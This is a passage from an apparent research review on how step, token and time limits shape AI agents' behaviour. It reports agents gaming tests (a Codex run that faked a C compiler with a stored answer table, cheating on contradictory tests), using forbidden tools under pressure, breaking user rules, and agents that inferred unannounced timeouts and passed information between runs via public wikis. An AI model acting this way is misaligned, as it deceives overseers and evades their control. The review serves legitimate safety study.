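| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 2.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then began pacing itself from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. The researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, and most of the difference between the two came from the model rather than the harness. A harness that announces the same time limit to both might therefore influence Astra's pace but have little effect on Fable's.

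Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long their finished runs had taken. Sol's typical error was 7% when it could consult the session. When the researchers removed timestamps and other cues from the transcript, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4 and those of the other two agents by about 2.6. Much of the error came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 even without the cues, so "temporally blind" is too strong a description of these agents. A transcript full of tool calls presumably gives them some sense of how long the work took.

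The experiment shows that some agents can keep time. It does not show that a deadline changes what they do, because the instruction set a period to fill and an agent that overran it faced no penalty. In some of Astra's runs that ended on time, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept until the period was up. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and enforced only a cutoff at twice the longest period requested for each task, without telling the agents. Forty-one of 1,991 runs reached the cutoff, and the paper does not report whether agents behaved differently as it approached.

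### Tokens

The model has the text of its conversation but no running count of the tokens in it. The conversation's length is also a poor guide to the harness's total, because every call adds the whole conversation to that total again. After 20 turns of 2,000 tokens each, an agent that judged its use by the conversation's length would estimate less than a tenth of the actual total.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models from five developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2, on 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They asked the models to predict how many tokens each repair would take before starting it. All eight guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The models predicted the amount of text they would write better than the amount they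 would read, and the text they read made up most of the cost.

Some of this error is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues ran every model four times on every problem, and on average the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many. Even a model that could predict its average token use exactly would often be wrong about a single run.

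The agent should be able to do better once the run is under way and it can see what it has used. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions requiring web-style searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse, where the budget was money, weeks and storage space. The researchers first recorded each run without a budget constraint. They then replayed it to the same model turn by turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it either to give a range for what it still needed or to say that the task was impossible within the budget.

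In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. On the software repairs, they contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. The models were also slow to recognise that a run would fail. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone, and they mostly changed their assessment in the last fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also misjudged how much of its context window remained.

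If agents recognise a token shortage this late, any pressure it causes should be concentrated near the end of the run, when little budget remains for the permitted route or an orderly stop. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the agents would have acted on their estimates, because the runs were already complete, but they calculated that ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failures. Agents seem to keep going when nothing stops them. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, every model used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Runs like these are the most likely to reach a cap, and the agent would still be working on the task when that happened.

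Agents thus tend to underestimate their tokens and overestimate their time, at least when they forecast before starting. Each of the three agents in AgentTime had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but Sol's median run took six when no duration was requested. If Sol relied on its forecast, it would judge a ten-minute limit too short for a typical task that it could finish in time. A time limit could therefore create pressure even when the agent has enough time, though no experiment has tested this. With tokens, an agent could think an announced budget was ample when it was about to exhaust it.

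### Silent timeouts and visible turn counts

Under a silent wall-clock timeout, the agent does not know the time limit and often does not know how much time has passed, so the timeout should mostly just cut runs short (the truncation effect). Anticipation is most plausible under an announced turn cap, because the agent knows the limit, can count its turns from the conversation, and can save the last ones for whatever it thinks matters most.

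The evidence for the second half of this prediction is weak. It comes mainly from one negotiation, where a single model responded to the limit by accepting a reasonable offer in time, as a user would want. None of these studies varied a coding agent's turn cap and recorded how the agent's choices changed as the cap approached. None tested a silent turn cap, where the agent's context shows that it has taken 40 turns but not whether the harness allows 50 or 500.

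If a September 2026 investigation by the Nightingale Collective is accurate, agents can discover a timeout that the harness never announces. The investigation, cited by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, described agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external "heartbeat" signal to work out when their runs would end. The same agents used public wikis to pass information from one run to another.

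These findings may also soon be out of date, because training can change how well a model keeps track of turns, tokens and time. Cheng and colleagues substantially raised the scores of several small open models by fine-tuning them on human judgments about when information goes stale. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy at telling whether a puzzle was still solvable within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. GPT-6 Astra kept to a requested duration far more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. A silent timeout that did not affect an older model's choices may therefore affect its successor's, if the newer model tracks elapsed time and has some reason to expect a cutoff.

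## Experiments that enforce or announce a budget

Many harnesses stop a run at a limit and also tell the agent about it, which makes it hard to say whether the limit or the announcement affected the result. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents compete over several rounds, the harness ends each editing phase after 30 turns or $1 of tokens, and adds a note of the turns and money used so far to every tool result. The designers wanted the cost limit to discourage agents from flooding their context with whole files. Agents almost never reached it, but certain models often used up their 30 turns. These runs can't show whether the note made the agents economise.

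To separate the effect of enforcing a limit from the effect of announcing it, a researcher has to vary enforcement and announcement independently on the same tasks. The experiments in this section do so to different degrees. They measure solved tasks, spending and when an agent stops, but not rule violations. They therefore test only whether knowing about a limit changes what an agent does, which is a precondition of the anticipation effect.

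### A placebo-controlled test of token caps

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran 5,835 attempts to repair short, faulty Python programs. Their main test used 136 programs and one open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. On each turn, the model submitted a complete corrected program, the harness ran hidden tests on it, and the model was told only how many passed. It had up to ten turns. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two turns, counting the input and output of every call. The harness ended the run if the next call might exceed the cap.

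The researchers ran each program four times in each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. Some conditions enforced the cap, and some added either a budget sentence or a placebo sentence to the instructions. The budget sentence stated the number of tokens available. The placebo was a neutral sentence of similar length that described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

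| Cap enforced? | Sentence added | Runs that solved the task | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap had by far the largest effect. It lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. The true drop in solved tasks may be somewhat larger, because a quarter of the runs without a cap reached an undisclosed safeguard limit of 40,000 tokens.

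Announcing the cap did not help. With the cap enforced, agents that knew their budget had a solve rate 2.8 points lower than agents that read the placebo (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). Nabi and colleagues had predicted that an announcement would reduce waste without doing harm, but the two groups spent almost the same number of tokens. Under a tighter cap, worth about one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2). The researchers ran this second test because announcing a tight cap had appeared to help by 7.4 points in a pilot on 18 other programs, but the effect was negative in the larger sample.

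Another variant added a countdown that showed the agent how many tokens remained before each attempt. Agents with the countdown solved 58.0% of tasks, compared with 58.7% for agents that instead received a neutral line about a log entry. Agents told to plan their work around the budget solved 56.5%, and agents warned that overspending would end the attempt solved 54.3%. These variants had only 138 runs each, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

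The wording may have mattered so little because the model mostly ignored the stated budget. In the 544 runs where the researchers stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it, the model used 9,281 on average, about six times as many. In 121 of those runs it continued to the undisclosed ceiling. It used 8% fewer tokens than in runs that mentioned no budget, so the figure may have had some effect.

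The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. The programs were single functions, the caps allowed one to four attempts, and the researchers ran compressed versions of the models on ordinary processors. A second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% of tasks without a cap but none in 108 runs with one, so its results could not show whether announcing the cap matters. Nabi and colleagues had planned their main test for a frontier model on repository-scale problems, but had no budget for it.

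The study offers little evidence about unsafe actions, mainly because the agent had almost no opportunity to take one. It couldn't edit the tests, run commands or see the inputs its program had to handle. The researchers also designed the study to detect a change of 10 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and they treat anything smaller as unimportant in practice. That threshold is too coarse for workarounds, which can be rare. If the usual rate is 1.7%, as in the 60 runs of Sonthalia and colleagues, and announcing a budget added two percentage points, the rate would more than double.

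### What a neutral sentence can do

Surprisingly, when the cap was enforced, a placebo sentence with no useful content raised the share of solved tasks by 7.2 points over no sentence (interval 4.0 to 10.5), while the budget sentence raised it by 4.4 points (0.7 to 8.1). A study without the placebo would have compared the announced cap only with the silent one and reported that announcing a budget helps, but the estimated effect of the budget sentence relative to the placebo is negative.

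Nabi and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that any extra sentence in the instructions shifts the model's output, regardless of its content. But they tested only one placebo in the instructions, and it mentioned an evaluation, so they cannot rule out that this content mattered. Such a placebo would be a poor choice for a study of rule-breaking, since a model might behave better if it thinks it is being tested.

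Neutral text can also change which action an agent chooses. In one experiment, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and appended a single sentence. When the sentence named no action, the model's preferred action changed in 9.6% of cases.

Experiments on pressure usually add words to a prompt, so they have the same problem. If agents told "you have two turns left" edit the tests more often than agents told nothing, some of the difference could come from the extra sentence rather than from the limit it describes. The placebo effect could also hide a real effect, as it would if any added sentence made agents more careful. Nabi and colleagues measured only solved tasks, so we can't tell from their work how large the placebo effect on workarounds is or which direction it goes. The safest comparison is with an equally long sentence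 that gives no information about the limit.

The negotiation experiments of Sehgal and colleagues included a control message that repeated the total time limit. This message changed the deal rate much less than showing the time left did, so the extra line of text alone doesn't explain the countdown's effect.

### Limits counted in actions

Agents respond more clearly when the limit is a number of actions. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. They limited tool calls rather than tokens, partly because tool calls determine how much an agent can find out, and partly because a sensible token budget is hard to set before a long task.

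The researchers first showed that a larger allowance does little by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.24 with a limit of 100, and its accuracy rose only from 10.5% to 12.6%. The researchers attribute this to agents stopping early, after finding an apparent answer or getting stuck, without being told that most of their budget is left. Similar search counts would also be expected if few runs reach the cap. Only 0.8% of the questions needed more than 50 calls, so raising the cap could change only a small number of runs.

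The researchers then added a tracker that reports the used and remaining calls after every tool result. With 10 calls allowed per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as the agent achieved without the tracker when allowed 100. Average searches rose from 7.87 to 8.48, and page visits from 0.60 to 1.09. With 100 calls allowed, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by between 1.0 and 2.6 points.

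Besides counting, the tracker starts with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each report includes the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". The researchers did not compare it with neutral text. The gains are also smaller than the 7.2 points that a placebo produced in program repair, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If the tracker works as Liu and colleagues believe, announcing a limit can lengthen a run, because an agent that sees a large remaining budget keeps searching. Something could go wrong in those extra steps even if the agent felt no pressure.

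*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents act on a deadline. The agents answer questions using a search tool that the researchers can make fail, so that it returns paragraphs about something else. When asked, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on 1 of 292 questions, and otherwise searched until its eight actions ran out.

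In one condition, Zhang and colleagues told agents that they could take at most eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. A counter showed the actions remaining, and agents had permission to answer from their own knowledge. The three smaller models now answered, but when the tool failed throughout, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited longer. The table gives the median action at which each model answered when the tool failed throughout.

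| Model | Median answer with 8 actions | Median answer with 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | about 6 | 7 |

Doubling the budget roughly doubled the number of tool calls the small models made but did not improve their success. The larger Qwen3-32B answered before the deadline, and doubling its budget moved its answer by only one action. It made 46% more tool calls, also without improving its success. Before the test, the researchers had predicted that it would behave like the smaller models.

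The doubled budget controls well for wording, because the instructions differed only in the number. A placebo effect could explain why agents with extra instructions answer more questions, but not why the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Permission to answer from memory can't explain the shift either, because on its own it left Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B almost unchanged and made Qwen3-8B answer early. The behaviour is therefore close to what an implicit deadline would produce, although the researchers stated this deadline on purpose.

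At the deadline, the agents answered without support from their search. The instructions allowed this, so it was not a workaround. It would be a workaround if a research assistant presented such a guess as a finding to a user who expected sourced answers. The experiment suggests that some agents would wait until their last action to guess, but it can't show whether they would guess against instructions.

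### One budget for several tasks

An agent asked to fix six bugs in one session faces a further difficulty, because turns used on the first bug can't be used on the sixth. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for each set. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model had used without a limit. In one version, the models had no tools and a budget of output tokens. In the other, they worked in a command-line environment with a budget of actions, and the harness reported how many remained.

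To judge how well the models divided the shared budget, the researchers also ran each problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best division in hindsight. The models fell short of that optimum in 71 of 72 comparisons and matched it in the other. On programming without tools, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 of six problems with the 20% budget, compared with a calculated optimum of 3.12.

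Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no agent can know in advance how much each problem needs. The calculation also picks the best option from estimates based on only five runs each, so it benefits from lucky results. Dividing the budget into six equal parts is a less demanding standard, but at the 80% level even that would have beaten three of the six models without tools according to the paper's abstract, and four according to its results section. This figure also relies on successes from the separate runs, so it is somewhat generous.

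Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the researchers had shuffled the order independently of difficulty. With the 20% budget, models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. A cap that looks generous for a whole session can therefore leave very little for the last task. If scarcity does lead to workarounds, they should be most common in later tasks, and a researcher who records only the session's total budget would not see why.

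Some failures had causes other than running short of actions. In the version with tools, most failures by GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 under the 20% budget were cases where the model had spent its actions on other problems. Under the 80% budget, several models more often made partial progress on a problem they had solved when given it alone, then gave up before submitting an answer. Models rarely changed strategy. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 made no substantive change in any assessed run, even though they could see how many actions remained.

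### Training agents to keep to a budget

Training can make models much more responsive to a stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing code over several turns. The budget was a number of steps, tokens or calls to other programs, and every turn included the total and the amount remaining. Before this training, the models made poor use of the information. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%.

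Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards success and ignores the budget, improved these results, but the models still tended to exceed the budget. They complied far more often once the reward depended on the budget. One scheme gives no reward for a run that exceeds the budget, even if it solves the task. Another gives −1, so a failure within budget scores higher than a success that exceeds it. The −1 scheme generally produced the best compliance, but its success rate within budget was on average 6.0 points below that of the best method, compared with 3.3 points for the zero-reward scheme.

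The trained agents also made more calls to other programs per step when steps were scarce: about 1.9 with a limit of 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. Models trained on success alone made around one call per step whatever the budget. Combining calls is a sensible way to save steps, and the instructions recommended it. But the agent sees no results between combined calls, so it has less opportunity to notice a mistake before acting on it.

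These rewards depend only on whether the task's checker accepts the result and how much the agent spent. A workaround that satisfies the checker within budget would earn full reward, while an honest solution that takes one step too many would earn nothing or −1. Such training might strengthen the anticipation effect in agents that have found these shortcuts. The −1 scheme also gives agents a reason to stop in time and accept failure, which would make them safer. The reported outcomes cover only success and spending, so they do not show which tendency is stronger.

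Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a related feature for several Claude models. The developer sets an advisory token budget for a whole task, and the model sees a running countdown. This is meant to let the model finish in an orderly way, by summarising its findings or reporting its progress, instead of being cut off mid-action. Anthropic recommends the feature for long tasks. If the countdown works as intended, announcing a limit would make a safe ending more likely.

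The limits used in training may matter even if the model is never told about them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. The trained models did better when they had many turns, but the advantage shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. Their individual actions had not improved. From the same position in a coding task, the trained model chose the better action in 46.8% of cases. That rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted an error into the previous step. The training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

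Some models correct their mistakes in later turns, and a low turn limit can end the run before they do. This can leave a mistake in place, such as a wrong change to a database, even though the model did not intend to break a rule. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the turn limit during training, and report that this improved results across different limits.

### Why the results differ

An agent can count its actions but has no running total of its tokens, which could partly explain why experiments found a clear response to a limit on actions but none to token caps. Nabi and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns. The difference in units can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained models in the AppWorld experiment exceeded their budgets even though they saw an exact count every turn, and two models in Wang and colleagues' contests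 never adjusted their strategy despite a visible count of actions.

The way an agent submits its work probably matters more. In the program-repair harness, every reply is a submission. The agent loses nothing by submitting early, so it has no decision to put off until the deadline and should use its last attempt the same way as its first. In the question-answering harness of Zhang and colleagues, an answer ends the run, so the agent has to choose between answering now and searching again, and a deadline forces it to answer. The coding agent with the failing tests similarly has to decide when to stop repairing and what to report. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied the submission rule while keeping the budget fixed.

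Whether a study finds an effect also depends on what it measures. Doubling the number of actions changed when the small question-answering models stopped and how many calls they made, but not how many questions they got right, so a study that measured only success would have found no effect. In program repair, neither success nor spending changed, so the choice of outcome measure alone does not explain the null result there. Measuring success and spending would still miss an agent that solves the same number of tasks by less acceptable means.

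A more capable model isn't necessarily better at using its budget. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. Wang and colleagues found that models with nearly equal scores on a general capability index divided a shared budget about as differently as models with less similar scores. The small models in the question-answering experiment kept to the deadline more closely than Qwen3-32B, which finished earlier. A researcher therefore can't assume that a stronger model will respond to a limit, or ignore it, just because a weaker one did.

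## Experiments that measure violations under scarce time, steps or attempts

Six experiments measured whether agents broke a rule, cheated on a test or skipped an important check, but each defined scarcity differently. Some researchers wrote a deadline into the prompt that the harness did not enforce. Others followed agents through longer runs, which gave the agents more steps rather than fewer. Two experiments enforced a limit on submissions or on the records an agent could check, and compared limits of different sizes. None of the six varied only a step cap, token budget or timeout and counted unsafe actions.

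### Rules that conflict with the goal

Jiang and Tang group the pressures on an agent into three types. Resource scarcity includes step budgets too small for the required checks and too little money for the authorised option. Environmental friction includes tools that keep failing, incomplete information and rules too rigid for the situation. Social inducement includes users who stress how much depends on the task and forbidden options that look efficient. Their main experiments did not vary a step budget.

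The researchers took tasks from three existing benchmarks (planning trips, using websites and calling online services) and added a medical scenario. They wrote strict rules that conflicted with what the user wanted. In their example, the user has to reach Tokyo by 09:00 and the rules forbid air travel. The agent searches the railways, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, tries some alternatives, and books a flight "as an exception". No permitted plan exists, so the agent should refuse and explain why.

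A separate model checked each step against the rules that applied to it. The table shows the average share of these rules that agents followed and the share of tasks in which they reached the goal, under low and high pressure. A justified refusal counted as reaching the goal if the task was impossible.

| Model | Rules satisfied, low pressure | Rules satisfied, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
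|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models satisfied fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety to succeed. That fits the results for GPT-4o, which reached the goal more often while breaking more rules, and to a small extent those for Llama-3-70B. The other three models did worse on both measures. A run with one serious breach among fifty clean steps would score well on safety, so the safety score is also not a harm rate.

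These results provide little evidence about how agents behave under a tight cap, because the deadline is part of the user's trip and the train arrives late whether the agent has 20 steps or 2,000. Under a tight cap, the agent could complete the task by permitted means if the cap were looser. The experiments therefore add to the evidence that agents break rules when a task has no honest solution.

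In a case study, Jiang and Tang compare an urgent version of a task with a control that has no urgent wording. They report that the agent in the control met the same deadlock and refused, explaining that no permitted route was available. The urgent version differs in its text as well as its deadline, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the pressure by separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that acts, so that the planner no longer saw the urgent messages or the failing tools. Under high pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro then satisfied 55.8% of the rules instead of 46.8%, and GPT-4o 56.1% instead of 54.5%. This recovered only about 40% of Gemini's loss and 10% of GPT-4o's. Jiang and Tang read the improvement as confirmation that the violations come from perceiving the pressure, but the planner still faced a goal that conflicted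 with the rules, which may account for much of the remaining loss.

### Scripted deadlines

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a choice between a permitted tool and a forbidden one, both simulated. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means an AI system copying itself or gaining resources without human approval. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the researchers told the agent that the service behind the tool was at fault, not the agent's request. The agent could complete the task only by using the forbidden tool.

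In each run, the agent first had up to 12 turns with the task alone. If it had not used the forbidden tool by then, the harness sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with up to 12 turns after each, so a run could last up to 156 turns. The messages in a run applied one of six kinds of pressure, such as time, money or threats to the agent's future.

Time pressure had five parts. For each, the researchers defined levels from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe) and used levels 1 to 9.

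| Part of the time pressure | Mildest level used | Strongest level used |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the deadline | More than 6 months | Less than 60 minutes |
| Operational loss from a delay | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Urgency of the instruction | Standard | Emergency protocol |
| Resources offered | 105% of normal | More than 2,000% of normal |
| Longest gap between progress checks | 1 month | 1 second |

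The sender changed too, from automated notifications in the early messages to senior executives or board members in the last ones.

On average, the twelve models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios when they received only the task, and in 46.9% over the full sequence of messages. The second figure combines all six kinds of pressure, so it does not isolate the effect of deadlines. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind raised misuse and that model families differed in which kinds affected them most.

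The comparison also mixes the effect of pressure with that of run length. Agents in the pressured runs had up to thirteen rounds of 12 turns to use the forbidden tool, while baseline agents had one round. The last column of the table shows the misuse expected over thirteen rounds if the messages had no effect and each round carried the same risk as the baseline.

| Model | Misuse in one round without pressure | Misuse over the full sequence | Misuse expected from thirteen rounds at the baseline risk |
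|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

For eleven of the twelve models, including the seven not shown, the rise is no larger than thirteen rounds at the baseline risk would produce. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds that level. The messages may still have had an effect by keeping the risk per round from falling. It would normally fall over a run because the scenarios that tempt an agent most drop out early. The headline increase doesn't separate misuse caused by pressure from misuse caused by extra turns. Separating them would require runs of equal length with neutral messages.

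For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, more than 90% of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which is some evidence that the messages had an effect. This is ambiguous for GPT-4o, which declared the task impossible at 52% of the pressure levels. Whenever an agent did so, the harness moved straight to the next, stronger message, so much of GPT-4o's activity came just after a message anyway.

That feature of the harness probably also raised the misuse rates. Giving up is a safe choice, and in many deployments it would end the run. Here the agent had to make the safe choice up to thirteen times, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as a failure. GPT-4o gave up more often than any other model and still had a misuse rate of 46.1%.

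#### From a scripted deadline to an unannounced cap

Sehwag and colleagues asked the models separately whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models said no in more than 99% of scenarios, so not knowing the rule does not explain the misuse. An agent under a tight turn, token or time limit might also break a rule it knows.

The deadlines are a poor guide to the effects of real limits because they existed only in the messages. An agent told it had less than an hour still had up to 12 turns before the next message. An agent could also be told it had one tool call left without the harness enforcing that limit. An ordinary announced cap is a number, with no executive's name or prediction of ruin attached, and may put much less pressure on the agent. These experiments give no evidence that an agent would anticipate a cap it isn't told about.

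The failing tool in PropensityBench is a closer match to an unannounced limit, because an agent whose permitted command always runs past the harness's timeout also sees the permitted route fail repeatedly. The most relevant figure is therefore the 18.6% baseline, which was measured without any deadline and ranged from 2.2% for o3 to 57.8% for Qwen 3 8B. The match is imperfect because agents could sometimes avoid a timeout legitimately by splitting the command into shorter ones.

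When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, average misuse over the full sequence rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's misuse rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The rates with harmless names may be the better guide to ordinary work, where a shortcut such as editing a test file rarely has an alarming name.

### Longer runs

Before their main experiments, Jiang and Tang ran a pilot with the trip-planning tasks, which normally take 10 to 20 steps. In one variant, they extended the runs beyond 50 steps, the opposite of what a tight cap does, and gave the agent no corrections along the way. In another, they added tool faults, such as temporary service errors and incomplete output. Agents satisfied a smaller share of the rules in both variants, and the drop was larger for requirements set by the user, such as a budget or a type of cuisine, than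 for common-sense ones.

Jiang and Tang interpret this as pressure that builds up without anyone adding it. Forgetting would explain the result equally well, and they blame forgetting for the smallest model's violations in their main experiments. A trip that exceeds the budget may also be a mistake. Whatever the cause, the pilot suggests that a lower cap would prevent some violations in tasks of this kind by ending the run earlier, which is consistent with the truncation effect.

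*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer programming projects. Each agent received a specification for one of 30 systems, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel, and a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. The researchers subtracted the finished code's pass rate on the hidden tests from its pass rate on the visible ones to get a gap in percentage points.

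An outer program repeatedly asked the coding agent to improve its code, and the researchers recorded the gap after every step. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for the Codex and Claude Code agents it started small and grew in later steps. The gap in the worst tenth of cases also persisted and often widened. If agents cut corners only because they had too little time, the gap should have closed as the search continued.

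Zhao and colleagues did not assign different budgets to different runs. This matters less for a silent cap, because an agent cannot respond to a limit it has no hint of. The gap at step ten therefore estimates what a silent ten-step cap would have left behind, but it does not show how an agent would behave if it knew step ten was its last.

In one of their cases, a longer search replaced honest work with a cheat. The task was to write a C compiler. Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same search it also produced a program that compiled nothing. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because it scored higher. A cap that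 ended the search before the table appeared would have left the genuine compiler in place.

Deliberate exploits of this sort were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. In one database project, each type of query had its own code, and a query that combined several types failed because those parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, meaning raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It could equally be unfinished or poorly designed work, particularly as weaker models had larger gaps. The growth of the gap with more search is therefore only partly evidence of cheating, and it does not measure how often agents used workarounds.

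The gap also grew with project size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' reference solution. Larger projects take more steps, but they are also harder to design well, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Limits on submissions

*ImpossibleBench* tested a submission limit enforced by the harness. In the main experiments, an agent could submit its work up to ten times, and after each failed submission the harness reported which tests had failed. The comparison runs did not allow multiple submissions. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, the average cheating rate was 33% without multiple submissions and 38% with them. On the original repairs, where an honest solution exists, the share of tasks solved was 80% without multiple submissions and 83% with them.

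The tighter limit therefore reduced cheating, as expected from truncation. The researchers instead suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed. Either way, removing the extra submissions eliminated only about an eighth of the cheating. If each of ten submissions had carried the same 33% chance of a first successful cheat, 98% of runs would have contained one. Agents that were going to cheat mostly seem to have done so at the first opportunity.

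An agent with several submissions also learns from the harness that the honest solution fails, feedback that an agent with one submission never gets. The benchmark counts only cheats that pass the tests, so an agent whose first cheat contains a bug scores as honest if it has one submission but can repair the cheat if it has ten. Some of the five-point rise may therefore reflect more successful cheating and not a greater willingness to cheat.

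The wording of the instructions affected cheating at least as much as the number of submissions allowed. On the same kind of repairs, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with one prompt and in 1% with another, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A laboratory that allows one submission but words its prompt loosely could therefore report more cheating than one that allows ten with a stricter prompt.

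### Limits on checking

A limit can also prevent an agent from checking all the information it relies on. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests this with an agent that inherits six one-line notes from earlier work, each linked to its source record. According to one note, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and the company should not use it again. In one condition, a newer record has withdrawn this ban, but the note has not changed. The agent can look up the records behind only two notes before it responds to a competitor's price cut, which makes the discount tempting.

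When six models chose which two notes to check, 34 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record. In another 150 cases, the harness replaced one of the two chosen notes with the decisive record, and 145 decisions agreed with it. Two records were therefore enough for a good decision, but the agents usually chose other notes. Results were similar for ten more models, with 92 of 250 decisions agreeing with the current record when the models chose both notes and 247 of 250 when the harness supplied the decisive record.

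These agents erred by obeying a ban that no longer applied, which is excess caution rather than a violation. A comparison condition came closer to a violation, because the ban was still in force but Nakayashiki had removed it from the note. An agent could learn of it only by looking up the record. Agents checked the record in about 70% of cases instead of about 20%, but still chose the banned discount in 32 of 150 cases in one run and 35 of 150 in another. The same can happen when compaction drops a rule from an agent's notes.

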